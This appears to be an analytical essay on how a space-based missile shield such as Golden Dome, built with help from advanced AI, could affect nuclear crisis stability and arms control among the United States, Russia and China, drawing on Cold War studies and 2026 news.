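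Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In remarks carried by Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, said an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. He called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate", given China's build-up and Russia's short-range weapons.

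Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that even a shield that doesn't work will speed up the arms race. Evidence from the 1960s supports their claim, since the United States armed itself against a Soviet shield that never became very capable.

The type of response matters as much as its size. Lair and colleagues consider one part of the Soviet "asymmetric response", changes to the missiles, mostly harmless to stability. They are much more worried about the other part, attacks on the shield, such as persistently blinding satellites or putting nuclear weapons in orbit.

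### Attacking the shield before it is finished

A rival that feared the finished shield might attack the project before it was complete, targeting the satellites or, much earlier, the AI that does the engineering.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that governments and thinkers have considered such attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. They expect sabotage of AI projects, which could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. To keep it under control, they recommend that states make their escalation steps clear, build data centres away from cities and let others see some of what happens inside them.

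This works better for AI projects in general than for a missile shield. A data centre that designs interceptors may also design medicines and write accounting software, and observers outside could not see which work it was doing. A rival could wait for proof until it was too late to act, or attack on suspicion.

Satellites are easier to judge, because any major power can count them as they are launched. Attacking them would kill nobody directly, and an attacker could start with a reversible method such as jamming. But the shield's owner would also rely on some of them for warning of a nuclear attack, and might mistake their loss for the start of one.

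In September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said that the United States had deployed a weapon in orbit. The Israeli site ynet reported that its stated purpose was to control space, and that Beijing and Moscow condemned the announcement. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that such statements could have far-reaching consequences (*US Space Weapon Claims Risk Igniting Orbital Arms Race*, 2026). A weapon that could protect interceptors from attack could presumably also attack a rival's satellites, and the rival would have to plan for both uses.

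The long record of failed missile defences probably gives rivals a reason not to attack a new one while it is being built. The United States lost interest in Brilliant Pebbles and cancelled it, so a Soviet attack on it would have been a pointless risk. Russia and China can likewise hope that Golden Dome's interceptors prove too expensive. Advanced AI would weaken that hope. If an American AI had just delivered several difficult weapons on time, Russia and China would have less reason to expect the shield to fail and more reason to act before the last quarter of it was launched.

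### Crises on a higher alert

New weapons take a long time to develop. Even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*. A state with three to five years' notice of a shield would therefore at first have to change how it operates its existing weapons. It could keep more submarines at sea, move mobile launchers out of their garrisons, give more officers the authority to fire, or adopt launch on warning.

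In the worked case, launch on warning solves B's problem immediately. If B fires all 1,000 warheads before A's arrive, A's partial shield stops 90 and A loses everything. The policy is tempting because it requires very little of B, but it means a false alarm could start the war.

Alerts are also hard to interpret. On the day of the joint statement in May 2026, Russia released what it said was footage of troops delivering nuclear warheads to mobile launchers during a large exercise. A country that moves its launchers out of their garrisons might be protecting them from an attack or preparing one. Arming the shield's interceptors only in a crisis would be similarly ambiguous, because the shield's owner would also arm them shortly before a first strike.

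Lamb and Grego expect a boost-phase defence to make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. The threatened side might automate as well, a risk Horowitz sees in states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz adds that militaries tend to overrate a new technology early on, when users stop looking for its errors. A government that rushed AI into missile warning because of a shield would be relying on it when errors were likely to go unnoticed. Britain, China, France and the United States, but not Russia, have said that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons.

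### Why some analysts expect defences to help

The argument so far assumes two rivals, but the world now has three large nuclear powers. Peters (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* that mutual vulnerability no longer works, because any two of them could together achieve first-strike superiority over the third. The worked case partly supports this. If B and an equally armed country C struck in turn, each destroying 90 percent of the warheads A had left, A would have about ten to deter both.

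Several Cold War and later studies also suggest that missile defences need not make nuclear war more likely. In a 1995 model, *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, small and medium-sized American and Russian defences increased those two countries' incentive to strike first, but reduced the other countries' incentives by more. In the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Games*, exercises based on Asia, players prepared and fired nuclear weapons less often as defences became more widespread. This is weak evidence about real leaders, because the players had nothing to lose. An older study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Interaction of strategic defenses with crisis stability*, found that a defence on one side reduced the number of weapons that landed without changing the study's measures of crisis stability. The worked case gives the same result if 500 warheads survive a first strike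 instead of 100, because the shield is then too small to matter to the attacker.

The risk of war depends heavily on what a defence protects. The Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’* reports on a 1985 study which found that missile defences, together with a different way of basing American missiles, could protect "a substantial fraction" of them from a Soviet first strike. Suppose A and B both used their partial shields to guard their nuclear forces and left their cities open. If each arriving warhead destroyed the same share of the forces still standing, about 150 of the victim's warheads would survive and the attacker would lose 99 percent, so neither side would gain by striking first.

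This is a good argument for short-range interceptors around missile silos but a poor one for interceptors in orbit, which must fire before anyone knows where a missile is going and so would also protect cities.

The benefit against accidents and small attacks is more straightforward. A shield that could stop one missile fired by mistake, or a few from a small state, might save a city and spare a president from having to decide quickly whether to retaliate.

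American defences may also get too much of the blame for other countries' build-ups. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a Virginia think tank, rejects the claim that the United States is in an arms race with Russia and China, pointing out that it has not modernised its strategic forces for decades. China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2020 to over 600, mostly before anyone had proposed Golden Dome. Older American defences may have contributed, but 44 interceptors hardly explain several hundred new silos. China may simply want an arsenal that matches its status, or one that could survive an American first strike even if the United States had no missile defences.

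The institute also dismisses the idea that defences are destabilising as a dated Cold War notion. But supporters of Reagan's programme made the same argument about a possible Soviet shield. The Heritage Foundation's *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* warned that the Soviets could strike first and use their defences to limit the damage from American retaliation. Among other things, it recommended making American missiles better able to penetrate those defences, and Russia says it is now doing much the same with its own missiles.

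### Making the transition safer

Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, found that two superpowers could move from mutual vulnerability to nearly complete protection without passing through a dangerous period if their defences could survive attack. A stable transition was less likely if the defences were vulnerable. Interceptors in orbit are easy targets. Kent and Thaler added that both sides would need effective bombers throughout, since bombers can retaliate even when missiles fail. But Golden Dome is also meant to stop aircraft and cruise missiles.

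The most direct safeguard is a limit on the number of interceptors. A constellation of 1,800 interceptors, enough by the Canavan-Teller formula to engage four of North Korea's present solid-fuel missiles, could engage only about six missiles from China's silos at Hami. In principle, a treaty could allow a shield against North Korea that left China's deterrent nearly intact. *Strategic Defenses* records an American precedent for choosing a middle size, the 1991 proposal by Senators Warner, Cohen and Lugar for 700 to 1,200 ground-based interceptors at five to seven sites.

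Other countries could count satellites in orbit, but they would struggle to tell which ones carried interceptors, especially if one satellite did several jobs, as in Booz Allen's proposal. They could not easily count spares in warehouses either. Using AI to operate the system adds a problem that did not arise under earlier treaties. If better software cut the release time from 75 to 45 seconds, the same satellites could engage 56 percent more missiles from Hami, but other countries would see no change, and counting satellites under a treaty would not reveal it.

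Rivals could instead share the defence, or at least its data. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not take the offer seriously. In June 1992 the American and Russian presidents issued a joint statement on a Global Protection System, but their countries never built one. A rival would learn how good the sensors were from the tracking data and how to fool them from the software. Somebody would also need the power to switch a shared shield off.

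Agreed cuts in arsenals appeal to supporters of defence, and Canavan argued that defences would make deep cuts possible. The order in which countries cut arsenals and build defences matters. If A and B cut their arsenals to 200 warheads while A kept its partial shield, and a first strike still destroyed 90 percent, A would lose 6 percent by striking first instead of 28. Kent and his colleagues likewise warned in 1988 that cuts alone might reduce stability, because the type and basing of the weapons matter more than the total. Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, but the talks broke down over Reagan's missile defence programme, as Mint recounts in *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

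Any arms control deal now needs agreement among the United States, Russia and China. The United States wants China included, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia supports China's refusal and wants Britain and France covered. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals. By late September the Kremlin was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

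On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised in a declaration to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no deadline or format and did not commit to a treaty, Gulf News noted in *'No winners in nuclear war'*. The declaration, which Global Times (2026) printed in full, does not mention missile defence.

Smaller steps may be more likely to succeed because they would not require anyone to count weapons. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. Governments could use it to explain a mistaken interception or a malfunctioning satellite before the other side decided that a war had started. They could also notify each other of space launches and of tests that arm the interceptors. These steps would not reduce A's advantage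 from striking first, but they might reduce the chance that A's leaders wrongly believed an attack was coming.
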